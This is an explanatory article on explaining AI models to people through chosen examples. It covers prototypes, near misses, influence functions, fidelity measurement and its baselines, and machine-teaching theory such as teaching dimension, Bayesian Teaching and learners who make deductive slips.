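# Explaining AI models to people by example: what learners predict correctly and what they misunderstand

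## Explaining a model by showing examples

An exemplar-based explanation is a set of inputs shown to a person together with the outputs an AI model gave for them. The person is not told the model's rule, but tries to infer it from these examples and apply it to new cases. This is one method of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build, use or check them.

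*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind with ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. In one trial, participants see a photograph of a barn beside four photographs from the network's training data, two of barns and two of flagpoles. Some also see saliency maps, which mark the pixels that counted most towards the network's decision. Participants then predict whether the network labelled the first photograph "Barn" or "Flagpole". The network chose "Flagpole", so participants who answer "Barn" predict its label incorrectly, even though the photograph does show a barn.

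The network here is the *target model*, the system whose behaviour needs explaining, and the participant is the *learner*. The rule the learner ends up with is the *learned hypothesis*. Learners may never put this rule into words, and it may differ from the model's rule even when their predictions are good.

### Which examples to show

The obvious example to show is a typical case, or *prototype*. Prototypes alone make a category look more uniform than it is, so some methods add *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. MMD-critic, a method from 2016, picks both. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2021) explains that the method uses a neural network's representations of all the images in a category to find a handful whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole category.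 For criticisms, it looks for images where the two distributions differ.

Most methods choose prototypes without using the model, according to the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023). Such prototypes summarise the data, and they become informative about the model only once somebody runs the model on them and shows the learner the outputs.

To understand one output, a person can look at the input's *nearest neighbours*, the training cases most similar to it. Deciding what "similar" means is difficult. If a method compares raw inputs, say pixel by pixel, the neighbours again reflect the data more than the model. Many methods therefore measure distance inside the network. If *h*(*x*) is the activations in the network's last hidden layer when it processes input *x*, the distance between two cases is ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖. Two photographs are then close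 if the network represents them in nearly the same way, however different they look to a person. This distance depends on the model, but it doesn't show the learner why the two are close. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may conclude that colour matters when the model was using shape.

An *influential case* is a training case that made a difference to what the model learned. The direct way to find one is to delete a case, retrain the model and see how its output changes, which is far too expensive to repeat across a large training set. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training case *z* and a test case *t*, the estimate is

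−∇ℓ(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

where ℓ is the model's loss (its measure of error), ∇ℓ is the direction in which a case pulls the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training data. Roughly, the formula asks whether the two cases pull on the same parameters, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the data resists the pull. The derivation assumes a convex loss and a model at its optimum. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition, and researchers disagree about how much that matters for explanation. There is a more practical worry too. Cases that the model fits badly pull hardest, so outliers can dominate the list, and a learner may struggle to see what an outlier has to do with the case at hand.

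The last kind, the *near miss*, goes back to Winston's work in 1970 on teaching a computer program concepts such as "arch". Two pillars with a roof across them make an arch. A tower of blocks is not an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that a learner gets little from seeing it. Two pillars pushed together under a roof are a near miss, because only the missing gap stops them from being an arch. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) use near misses to explain what a system has already learned. Their simplest case is a family tree in which Ian is Kate's grandfather. Jodie is also a parent of one of Kate's parents, but she is not Kate's grandfather because she is female. This contrast shows the learner that sex is part of the rule.

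For a classifier, a near miss is an input almost identical to the one in question that gets a different output. The better-known *counterfactual* works the same way, but is usually an invented case. For example, the bank refused you a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it on £45,000. Rabold and colleagues restrict their near misses to individuals already in the data. This guarantees that the example is realistic, but real data sets seldom contain a case that differs only in the feature one wants to vary. Methods that generate the missing case get closer to the original input, but the images they produce are often unrealistic.

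Which kind of example is useful depends on what the learner wants to know. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global interpretability, knowing what patterns a model follows in general, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision. Someone checking a lending model for bias needs the global kind, and prototypes and criticisms are a reasonable start. A rejected applicant needs the local kind and would get more from a near miss. Influential cases can serve either person, because they can be the training cases that shaped a single output or those that shaped the whole model. The barn trial is local, because Yang and colleagues chose the four photographs for that one barn. A learner who has seen many such sets has seen how the model behaves around many individual cases, which may or may not be enough to understand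 the model as a whole.

### The case for examples over rules and scores

A group at the University of Bergen and the Valencian Research Institute for AI has made the main argument for explaining by example. The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* page lists the group's principal investigators as Jan Arne Telle, César Ferri, José Hernández-Orallo and Pekka Parviainen. They come from machine teaching, the inverse of machine learning. In machine teaching, the teacher already knows the rule and looks for the smallest set of examples, the *teaching set*, that will lead a learner to it.

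Their project description, published by the Research Council of Norway, argues that because every machine-learning model has learned from data, data is "the natural common language between the user and this model". A person cannot interpret a network's millions of weights, but both the person and the network can process a labelled photograph. From a few such examples, the person builds their own mental model of the system, using concepts they already have. This avoids the need to describe the network in words, which the reader might understand differently.

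To explain a model by stating a rule, somebody must find a rule that matches the model and that a person can still follow. Where such a rule exists, examples are unlikely to explain the model better. In the family-tree example, the rule is that A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B. Showing people family trees would not teach them this faster. But rules lose this advantage as they get longer. In the experiments of *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), a machine-learned rule helped people only if it was short and easy to execute, and other rules could leave them worse off than people who had learned unaided. Nobody has a short rule for a network like ResNet-50.

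Ferri (2021), in *Comparing Learning Systems with Machine Teaching*, points out that a set of examples sufficient to teach a concept is usually shorter than a program that expresses it. The examples can be shorter because the learner already finds some rules more plausible than others. Given "on off on off on", practically everyone continues with "off". Many other rules fit those five words, but people find simple alternation more plausible before they see any examples. These initial expectations are the learner's *prior*, and a teacher who misjudges them will choose the wrong examples.

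Feature scores instead tell the learner precisely how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give the example of a film review that reads "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which a classifier judged positive. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. Suppose the learner must now predict the classifier's output for a version with "bothers" in place of "sucks". The scores include no weight for "bothers", so the learner has to judge whether the two words would count about the same. Exemplar-based explanations require this kind of generalising from a known case to a new one from the outset.

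But if learners build the explanation in their own terms, as Bergen and Valencia argue, it exists only in their heads and nobody else can check it directly. An engineer can compare a written rule with the model clause by clause, but finding out what someone has learned from a set of examples requires testing them.

### Measuring whether the learner understood

Asking learners to rate an explanation is easy, but it seems to be a poor way to judge the explanation. Testing how well they predict the model's behaviour is safer. Hase and Bansal had people do both and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, although their confidence intervals were wide enough to allow for a modest link.

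The quantity of interest is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the learner's prediction matches the target model's output. When the model makes a mistake, the faithful answer differs from the accurate one. In the barn trial, the faithful answer is "Flagpole" because that is the model's output, even though the accurate answer is "Barn".

Researchers measure fidelity with two tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In *forward simulation*, the learner predicts the model's output for an input. In their version, the learner receives the explanation and the input together, but Hase and Bansal noted that many explanations reveal the output. They therefore test on *held-out cases*, inputs that were not among the examples. Their participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, put them aside, and then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Held-out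 cases are essential for testing exemplar-based explanations, because a learner who sees a familiar case again can answer from memory without having inferred anything.

*Counterfactual simulation* starts from an input whose output the learner already knows and asks what happens when the input changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to name the change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal make the change themselves and ask for the new output, which is much easier to score. But their automatic edits turned the film review into "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", a sentence no reviewer would write. They defend such inputs by arguing that the model's response to them is also part of its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid unnatural inputs by taking their altered cases from real records, for example by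 pairing two patients whose descriptions differ in at most two features.

### Three baselines

Whether 55% fidelity is a good result depends on what learners would have scored without the examples. With two equally likelyAI labels, random guessing gets 50% on average. Someone who always gives the true answer matches the model whenever the model is right, so if the model is right on 95% of test cases, anyone who can recognise the pictures can get 95% fidelity while knowing nothing about the model. People may also have sensible expectations about what an AI will do before they see any examples.

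Yang and colleagues dealt with the true-answer problem by including twice as many of the network's errors as its correct answers. The middle column below shows their results. The right-hand column, calculated from their data, shows what the same behaviour would have scored on a test where the network was right nine times out of ten.

| Who is predicting | Fidelity, network right on a third of cases | Fidelity, network right on 90% of cases |
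|---|---|---|
| Someone flipping a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who always gives the true label | 33% | 90% |
| People who saw no examples | 49.8% | about 80% |
| People who saw examples and saliency maps | 55.0% | about 75% |

The calculation takes how often each group matched the network when it was right (85.3% without explanations, 78.9% with them) and when it was wrong (32.5% without, 44.0% with), and weights those rates by the new mix of right and wrong answers. It assumes people would have behaved the same way on the other test, which is plausible because they got no feedback between trials and could not easily have noticed the mix.

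In the actual experiment the explanations raised fidelity by about five points. On the other test they would appear to have *lowered* it by about as much, with the same people giving the same kinds of answers. The two groups would tie on a test where the network was right about 64% of the time. So the explanations made people better at expecting the network's errors and slightly worse at expecting its correct answers, and whether that counts as an improvement depends on which of the two a learner needs. The 49.8% is misleading in its own way. It looks like coin-flipping, but these people were mostly predicting that the network would give the answer they would give themselves, a habit known as *belief projection*. (The saliency maps share the credit for the gain, so it can't all go to the examples.)

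Because a high baseline leaves little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (fidelity with explanation − fidelity without) / (1 − fidelity without)

A value of 1 means the explanation made predictions perfect, and a negative value means it made them less accurate. For Yang and colleagues' experiment, the value comes to about 0.10, or a tenth of the possible improvement.

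Predictors tested "without explanation" may still have seen examples, however. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the predictor answers once before and once after receiving an explanation, and the score is the difference. Even in the first round, it sees one input with the model's answer. Hase and Bansal's participants had seen 16 examples by the time they made their first predictions. Both designs are suited to measuring what a further explanation adds, but they can't show what predictors learned from the examples themselves.

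Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 69.7% in that first round of the forward test, on items balanced so that always giving the true label would score 50%. Without a group that saw no examples, nobody can tell how much the 16 examples contributed to that score. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as the learners, on text-classification tasks balanced in the same way, and told them only the task and the names of the categories. On several data sets these learners still scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the target model's errors without seeing any of its outputs. Language models may well share mistakes with another text classifier that people would not share, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to human learners.

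## How a teacher chooses examples, and what it must know about the learner

Machine teaching starts with a known rule and looks for a few examples that would teach it. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) compare the teacher to a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot transfer that ability directly to a student. The geologist has to choose rocks to show, and the best choice depends on how students learn from them.

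When the purpose is to explain an AI model, the rule to teach is the model's behaviour, and the teacher is normally a program that selects the examples. Nobody has to be able to write the rule down, as long as the teacher can run the model on any input and record the output. Determining what the teacher needs to know about the learner is harder.

### Two examples for a cut-off

Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a whole-number score from 0 to 100 and approves those who score 62 or more. The learner knows that the model uses a cut-off, but not what it is. Two examples are enough to work it out. If the model refused an applicant who scored 61 and approved one who scored 62, the cut-off must be 62.

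Random applicants would be far less useful. After seeing *k* of them, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies somewhere between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, that gap shrinks roughly as 1/*k*, so finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner who can choose which cases to ask about needs about ten, because asking about the middle of the remaining range halves it each time. A teacher needs two examples whatever the precision, one on each side of the cut-off and very close together.

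A learner who asks questions is at a disadvantage because they don't know the answers in advance. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) includes a proof that such a learner gains at most one bit per yes-or-no answer on average, equivalent to halving the possibilities. A teacher who knows the target rule can pick the case on which most of the wrong rules fail. People who explore a model by trying inputs are in the same position as the learner who asks questions, so well-chosen examples could in principle save them a lot of work.

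### Teaching sets and teaching dimension

The standard definitions come from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which appeared in a journal in 1995. The *hypothesis class* *C* is the set of all rules the learner is able to consider. A rule is *consistent* with some labelled examples if it gives each of them the label shown. A *teaching set* for a rule *c* is a set of examples with which *c*, and no other rule in *C*, is consistent. The *teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule in the class is hardest to teach:

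TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of [ min |*T*| over all teaching sets *T* for *c* ]

To teach a cut-off rule, a teacher needs two examples in the worst case. Learners who query the model themselves need at least as many examples in the worst case as a teacher would, because any queries that identify a rule could also serve, with their answers, as the teacher's examples.

The definition requires examples that work for every learner who picks a rule consistent with them. This prevents cheating, such as a private agreement that showing applicant number 17 means "rule number 17".

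If the learner also considers intervals, in case the model turns down people with very high scores, the same two examples no longer settle the rule, even though the model hasn't changed. "62 or more" still fits them, but so do "62 to 80", "62 to 95" and "exactly 62", and 39 rules fit in all. A third example, an approved applicant with a score of 100, rules out the other 38. If scores had no upper limit, no finite set of examples would be enough, because some interval would always end just above the highest score shown.

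The teacher needs four examples to teach the interval from 62 to 80, at 61, 62, 80 and 81. Goldman and Kearns showed more generally that teaching a box in *d* dimensions takes 2 + 2*d* examples: two opposite corners, plus one case just outside each of the 2*d* faces.

Near misses, which differ from a positive case in a single feature, also appear in this theory. For example, a model might look at five yes-or-no facts and approve applicants who have a job, live in the country and have never defaulted. The other two facts, whether they are married and whether they own a car, are irrelevant. If the learner considers all rules of this form ("approve if these facts hold"), five of the 32 possible applicants are enough to identify the rule. The teacher first shows two approved applicants who agree on the three relevant facts and differ on both irrelevant ones. It then shows three refused applicants,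 one for each relevant fact, who differ from the first approved applicant only in that fact. This method takes *r* + 2 examples for *r* relevant facts, provided at least one fact is irrelevant.

Some classes that look simple take many more examples to teach. A small set of examples can't rule out an isolated exception if the learner thinks there could be one anywhere. Suppose the model approves every score from 0 to 100, but the learner thinks it might reject one of them. Each approved applicant rules out only one possible exception, so the teacher must show all 101 scores. If the learner were certain that there was an exception, showing it would be enough.

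This example also shows how teaching differs from learning from random examples. The usual measure of how many random examples a class requires is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The class of rules with at most one exception has a VC dimension of 1 and a teaching dimension of 101, while in other classes the teaching dimension is the smaller of the two. How the two are related in general under more lenient definitions of teaching was still an open question when two recent papers appeared. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) considers the easiest rule in a class to teach, rather than the hardest, and studies whether its teaching set always has a size proportional to the VC dimension. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) studies a model in which teacher and learner may coordinate, as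 long as no two rules each fit the other's teaching set.

Finding the smallest teaching set is hard even when the teacher knows the class of possible rules. Each example eliminates the rules that disagree with it, and the teacher must eliminate all the wrong ones with as few examples as possible. Goldman and Kearns proved that this is the same as the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds the smallest set. Repeatedly choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules gives a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

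There is a bigger obstacle for explaining AI, which is that the target rule may not be in the learner's class at all. A person can hardly entertain every function that a network with millions of weights can compute. A teaching set in the strict sense then doesn't exist, and the teacher has to settle for getting close. Zhu and colleagues write this as minimising

‖*θ̂* − *θ**‖² + *η*|*D*|

where *θ** is the target, *θ̂* is what the learner infers from the examples *D*, and *η* sets how much each extra example costs. To calculate *θ̂*, the teacher needs to know how the learner learns.

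### When the teacher knows nothing about the learner

Teachers of people usually lack that knowledge. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Teaching a black-box learner* that without this knowledge or any feedback, a teacher must in general label every possible input.

One of their proofs uses a construction that is easy to follow with three features. The model approves these applicants:

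| Applicant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The model approves three applicants and refuses their mirror images, which have the same numbers with minus signs. The learner puts a cut-off on one feature and ignores the others, but the teacher doesn't know which feature. For a learner who uses feature 2, applicant B and its mirror image are a complete teaching set, because they have the values closest to zero on that feature. If the teacher leaves B out, this learner sees approved applicants with values of 2 and 3, and may put the cut-off at 1.5 and wrongly expect the model to refuse B. The same argument works for every other applicant, so the teacher must show all six. With *k* features, the teacher must show all 2*k* inputs, although each possible learner needs only two.

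This is a worst case, built so that every input matters to some possible learner. A teacher with a shortlist of possible hypothesis classes can combine the teaching sets for each, so ten classes that need two examples each require at most 20. But the construction is still a problem for the strategy of showing examples near the model's decision boundary, because which examples are near it depends on how the learner represents them.

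Feedback makes a large difference. In the interactive version, the teacher shows some examples, quizzes the learner on the inputs, and uses the mistakes to choose the next examples. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues works as follows:

1. Every one of the *m* inputs starts with a weight of 1/*m* and a randomly drawn threshold.
2. After each quiz, the teacher doubles the weights of the inputs that the learner got wrong, and repeats this until those weights add up to at least 1.
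3. When an input's weight passes its threshold, the teacher shows it as an example.
4. The process ends when the learner makes no mistakes.

The inputs that a learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the likeliest to become examples. To see why there won't be too many of them, think of the best teaching set for this learner, which has *t* members that the teacher doesn't know. Every wrong rule must fail on at least one member, or it would be consistent with the whole set. So each round of doubling doubles the weight of at least one member. No weight ever exceeds 2, which means that there can be at most *t* log₂(2*m*) rounds of doubling. From this it follows that the expected number of examples is at most

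(1 + *t* log₂(2*m*)) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))

where *N* is an upper limit on the number of rules in the class and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. For a cut-off among a million inputs, with *δ* at 5%, the formula gives about 720 examples. A teacher who knew the class would need two, and one with neither knowledge nor feedback might need the full million.

The method often did well in tests with machine learners. From 4,000 points in two moon-shaped clusters, it found 19 that brought one learner's accuracy to within a percentage point of training on the full set. For a different learner and 60,000 handwritten digits, it needed 4,445.

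Each quiz covers every input. In the cut-off example, that could mean about 40 quizzes of a million questions each, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that their method suits machines better than people. A cleverer method could not avoid the problem entirely, because the learner might believe in an exception at any input the teacher has neither shown nor asked about. Anyone who wants to teach people with a handful of examples therefore has to assume something about how people learn.

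### Bayesian Teaching

One option is to assume that the learner updates probabilities. The learner starts with a prior over rules and, after seeing examples, ends up more confident in some rules than in others. In Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, the teacher favours examples that make the learner confident in the right rule:

*P*_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ *P*_learner(*h* | *d*)^*α*

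Here *d* is a set of examples, *h* is the target rule and *α* controls how choosy the teacher is. At *α* = 0 the teacher picks at random among examples consistent with the rule, and as *α* grows it gets closer to always picking the best set. The experiments used *α* = 1, where the teacher is twice as likely to choose a set that leaves the learner twice as confident in the rule.

Yang and Shafto, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2017), proposed using this idea to explain AI models. With a finite number of possible example sets, their equation is

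*P*_T(*x* | *Θ*) = *P*_L(*Θ* | *x*) *P*(*x*) / Σ_*x′* *P*_L(*Θ* | *x′*) *P*(*x′*)

*Θ* is the target model, or the part of it that needs explaining, and *x* is a subset of the training data. *P*_L(*Θ* | *x*) is the probability that the learner assigns to *Θ* after seeing *x*. *P*(*x*) is any preference the teacher has among example sets, such as a preference for small ones. The sum runs over all the subsets the teacher could have shown.

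In the bank cut-off example, the learner might consider three rules: "62 or more" with a prior of 0.6, "62 to 80" with 0.3, and "50 or more" with 0.1. The teacher has three pairs to choose from and no preference among them.

| Examples | Rules still standing | Learner's confidence in "62 or more" | Chance of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 refused, 90 approved | "62 or more" | 100% | 44% |
| 61 refused, 62 approved | "62 or more", "62 to 80" | 67% | 29% |
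| 20 refused, 70 approved | all three | 60% | 26% |

The best pair is no longer the one closest to the cut-off, because a learner who thinks "62 to 80" is possible learns more from seeing 90. A teacher who follows the equation shows the best pair less than half the time, though this would rise to 98% with *α* = 10. Machine teaching in its usual form would always show it.

The sum in the denominator is hard to compute for real data sets. A thousand images contain more than 41 billion different sets of four, and the teacher would have to work out what the learner would conclude from each. Yang and Shafto therefore approximate the sum by sampling some of the sets. Yang and colleagues used this general approach to choose the barn and flagpole photographs in their later experiment.

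The 2014 model goes further than the 2017 equation, because its learner also reasons about the teacher. The learner asks how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples under each rule:

*P*_learner(*h* | *d*) = *P*_teacher(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / Σ_*h′* *P*_teacher(*d* | *h′*) *P*(*h′*)

The teacher's choice depends on how the learner draws inferences, and the learner's inferences depend on how the teacher chooses, so the model solves for a pair of strategies that fit each other. Shafto and colleagues tested it with a game in which one person marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and another guesses the rectangle. Of the 73 students, 18 played the teacher. When they placed two points, those inside the rectangle were mostly in its corners (87%, after correcting for area) and those outside were nearly all close to its edge (97%). Students who believed that a teacher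 had chosen the points also drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while students who had picked their own points did not.

So people seem to treat a teacher's examples as hints, at least for rectangles. This can help a great deal, because a learner who sees 61 refused and 62 approved may reason that a helpful teacher would have mentioned an upper limit if there were one, and rule out the intervals without a third example. But it could also mislead learners, because many methods choose prototypes only to summarise the data, and a learner who assumes that every example is a hint about the model will draw conclusions that the examples weren't chosen to support.

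### Simplicity and teaching size

Another way to model the learner is to assume that they take the simplest rule that fits the examples. A learner who can consider every rule that a computer program can express needs some preference like this, because examples alone can't identify the program. *The Teaching Size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) starts with a program that turns 0 into 1 and 00 into 11. The program might swap 0s and 1s, or it might write a 1 for every digit. One more example would separate these two, but infinitely many programs agree on any finite set of examples and differ elsewhere.

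Their learner goes through programs in order of length and stops at the first that fits. The teacher must then find examples that eliminate only the programs earlier in the list. The *teaching size* of a concept *c* is

TS(*c*) = min { *δ*(*S*) : the shortest program consistent with *S* computes *c* }

where *δ*(*S*) is the number of bits it takes to write down the examples *S*. They count bits because the number of examples can mislead. A single example may identify a concept and still be so long that no learner could process it.

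The scheme doesn't work in its pure form because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish, and so no general way to find the shortest one that fits the examples. Telle and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how long each program may run. Their teacher goes through example sets from smallest to largest, finds the shortest program that fits each set within the time limit, and records the set and its program in a "teaching book". They proved that this method can teach every function that always gives an answer and can be computed within a fixed time limit. They also ran it on a small programming language, where short example sets taught tasks such as reversing or shifting a string of letters.

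A learner's prior knowledge can change which rules are simple for them. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) study how to order several concepts for a learner who can use earlier concepts to build later ones.

If the learner has a simplicity prior, meaning that it favors simpler rules, the original two examples are again enough to teach the bank's model, even if the learner considers intervals. "62 or more" contains one number and "62 to 80" contains two, so the learner chooses the cut-off. The teacher only has to rule out alternatives that are simpler than the correct rule.

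### When the assumed learner is the wrong one

But 61 is odd and 62 is even, so a learner who sees 61 refused and 62 approved might conclude that the model approves even numbers, a rule with no cut-off. Whether that rule is simpler than "62 or more" depends on the language in which the learner thinks. If the teacher's language has no short expression for "even", the teacher won't anticipate this mistake and won't add an example that would prevent it, such as an approved applicant with 63.

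Zhu and colleagues work through a numerical case. The target is the line *y* = *x*, which has a slope of 1, and the learner estimates the slope cautiously, pulling it towards zero. From one example (*x*, *y*), the learner's estimate is

slope = *xy* / (*x*² + *λ*)

where a larger *λ* means more caution. A teacher who believes that *λ* is 1 shows the point (1, 2), and a learner who really has *λ* = 1 arrives at a slope of exactly 1. A learner with *λ* = 2 arrives at 2/3.

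The point (1, 2) is not on the line, because the teacher exaggerated to make up for the learner's caution. Someone explaining an AI model can't do this, because each example must show the output the model really gave. An honest teacher could show (10, 10) instead, and the same formula gives 0.99 for the first learner and 0.98 for the second. Neither is exact, but a mistake about the learner now makes little difference. Extreme examples help here only because both learners assume a straight line through zero.

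If one set of examples has to serve many people, some of them will differ from the learner the teacher assumed. Zhu and colleagues note that no single set can in general teach everyone perfectly, even when the teacher understands each learner. The teacher can aim for the best average result or the best result for the worst-served learner, and these goals may require different examples.

Shafto and colleagues argue that choosing examples by probability is safer than always choosing the best set, because the best set for an imagined learner may be a poor one for the real learner. The bank example suggests that this isn't always so. Suppose the teacher forgets that the learner might consider "62 to 80". The pair with 90 and the pair with 62 then look equally perfect to the teacher. If it picks only between these two, the real learner's confidence in the right rule averages 83%. If it follows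 the Bayesian Teaching equation, the average is 76%, because it sometimes shows the pair with 20 and 70. Choosing by probability makes the teacher rely less on a set it has wrongly rated as best, but it also means sometimes showing sets that are poor for both the imagined and the real learner.

*MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2023; journal version 2024) compares learners who weigh rules by a prior with learners who find all rules equally plausible beforehand. Both kinds also have beliefs about how likely each example is under each rule. For labelled examples of yes-or-no rules, going without a prior raises the number of examples needed for the hardest rule by at most one. This doesn't show that the prior matters little when teaching people, because the theorem compares the most teachable learner of each kind, with every belief set to make teaching easy, and people's beliefs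 aren't set that way. The paper also confirms for these learners the pattern seen with the intervals. Loosely speaking, adding rules to the class increases the number of examples needed, while adding possible examples to choose from reduces it.

### Learners who make slips

All these models assume that the learner can tell without error whether a rule fits an example. People and language models can't always do so. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) gives the example of a learner deciding whether the rule "prime numbers" covers 27. If they mistake 27 for a prime, they may keep a rule that they should have dropped. The opposite mistake, thinking that a rule doesn't fit an example when it does, is worse for a learner who discards every rule that seems to fail, because a single mistake can eliminate the right rule for good.

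They contrast this naive learner with a prudent one, who keeps all the rules and picks whichever seems to fit the most examples. Suppose there are two rules, which disagree about both of two possible examples. The learner misjudges whether a rule fits the first example 10% of the time, and the second 20% of the time. The chance of ending up with the right rule alone is then as follows (the figures for the naive learner with both examples and for single examples follow from the same error rates):

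| Examples shown | Prudent learner | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| The harder one | 64% | 64% |
| The easier one | 81% | 81% |
| Both | 89% | 71% |

A teacher who ignores the learner's slips has no reason to prefer the easier example, since a perfect learner could identify the rule from either one. Adding the harder example to the easier one helps the prudent learner but harms the naive learner, who gets another opportunity to reject the right rule. Telle and colleagues proved that extra examples never hurt the prudent learner if the chance of a slip depends only on the example and stays below one half.

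Because no teacher can guarantee success with such learners, they replace exact teaching with a weaker goal:

*P*[ sim(*L*(*S*), *c**) ≥ *q* ] ≥ *p*

After seeing the examples *S*, the learner should, with probability at least *p*, hold a rule *L*(*S*) that agrees with the target *c** on at least a share *q* of inputs. Agreement can be tested either by having the learner state the rule and someone else apply it without mistakes, or by having the learner apply it, perhaps making further mistakes. The second test is closer to fidelity, which depends on the predictions people actually make.

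To see whether slips matter in practice, the researchers used GPT-5-nano, a small language model from 2025, as the learner. The possible rules were "multiples of 5", "multiples of 7", and the same for 11, 13 and 17. They first measured how often the model misjudged whether each of these five divides each number up to 1,000. Then they showed it a number that only one of the five divides, and asked which one. When they chose numbers that the model had found easy to check, it answered wrongly less than 10% of the time, and often never. With other numbers it was often wrong more than half the time, and occasionally every time. The link between easy checking and correct answers was weaker in a harder version with two examples, one that fitted the rule and one that didn't.

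The study deliberately used a weak model because stronger ones make almost no errors on this task. The question also listed all five possible rules, so the model only had to check them, whereas a person looking at a classifier's outputs first has to think of the possible rules.

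## How a learner can answer correctly with the wrong rule

A learner can hold the wrong rule and still predict the model correctly almost every time. Slips can also lead a learner who holds the right rule to give wrong answers.

Suppose a model classifies pictures that can contain any of the letters A, B and C. Its rule is "A and (B or C)", so it outputs "yes" when A appears with at least one of the other letters. A learner who has seen some examples believes the rule is "A and B". The two rules give different answers for only one of the eight possible combinations of letters, counting the blank picture. When the picture has A and C but no B, the model outputs "yes" and the learner predicts "no".

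If each letter appears in half the pictures, independently of the others, this learner's fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%, but someone who always answered "no" would still get 62.5%.

### Three kinds of difference

Some rules differ only in their wording. "(A and B) or (A and C)" gives the same answer as "A and (B or C)" for every picture, so a learner understands the model's behaviour equally well with either rule. A less obvious rewording is "A plus any other letter", which also gives the same answers as long as A, B and C are the only letters.

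Now suppose that some pictures also contain a D. For a picture with just A and D, the rule "A plus any other letter" gives "yes", but the model outputs "no". A learner with this rule would get 100% on any test without Ds and still be wrong about the model. Usually, many rules agree on every tested input but differ on others. With three letters, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, because each of the eight combinations can get a "yes" or a "no", and a test that covers all eight leaves only one possible rule. With four letters, there are 16 combinations, so the same test covers half of them and leaves 256 rules that fit every answer.

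The learner who believes "A and B" has a different problem. Their rule agrees with the model's on most inputs, and all the disagreements fall in one region. How much this costs them depends on how often that region comes up. If *q* is the share of pictures without B that contain C, then

fidelity = 1 − *q*/4

because half the pictures have an A and half lack a B. With independent letters *q* is 50% and fidelity is 87.5%. If C appears in only 4% of the pictures that lack B, fidelity is 99%. If C never appears without B, fidelity is 100%, and the test can no longer detect the difference at all. Throughout, the learner is wrong about every single picture that has A and C but no B.

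The table compares this learner with three others. In the middle column, C still appears in half the pictures that have a B.

| Learner's rule | Independent letters | C in 4% of pictures without B | Only pictures with A and C but no B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 62.5% | 74% | 0% |
| "A and B" | 87.5% | 99% | 0% |
| "A" | 87.5% | 76% | 100% |
| "At least two letters" | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

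With independent letters, three learners with three different misunderstandings get the same score. In the middle column, "A and B" scores far higher than the others, but in the last column it does no better than always answering "no". The normalised gain doesn't reveal the problem either. Relative to always answering "no", "A and B" has a normalised gain of 0.67 in the first column and 0.96 in the middle one.

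### What a perfect score can rule out

Suppose a learner correctly predicts the model's output on 16 held-out cases. If the learner's rule disagreed with the model's on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. A perfect score therefore rules out disagreement above about 17% at 95% confidence, but not smaller disagreement. With one mistake, the limit rises to about 26%.

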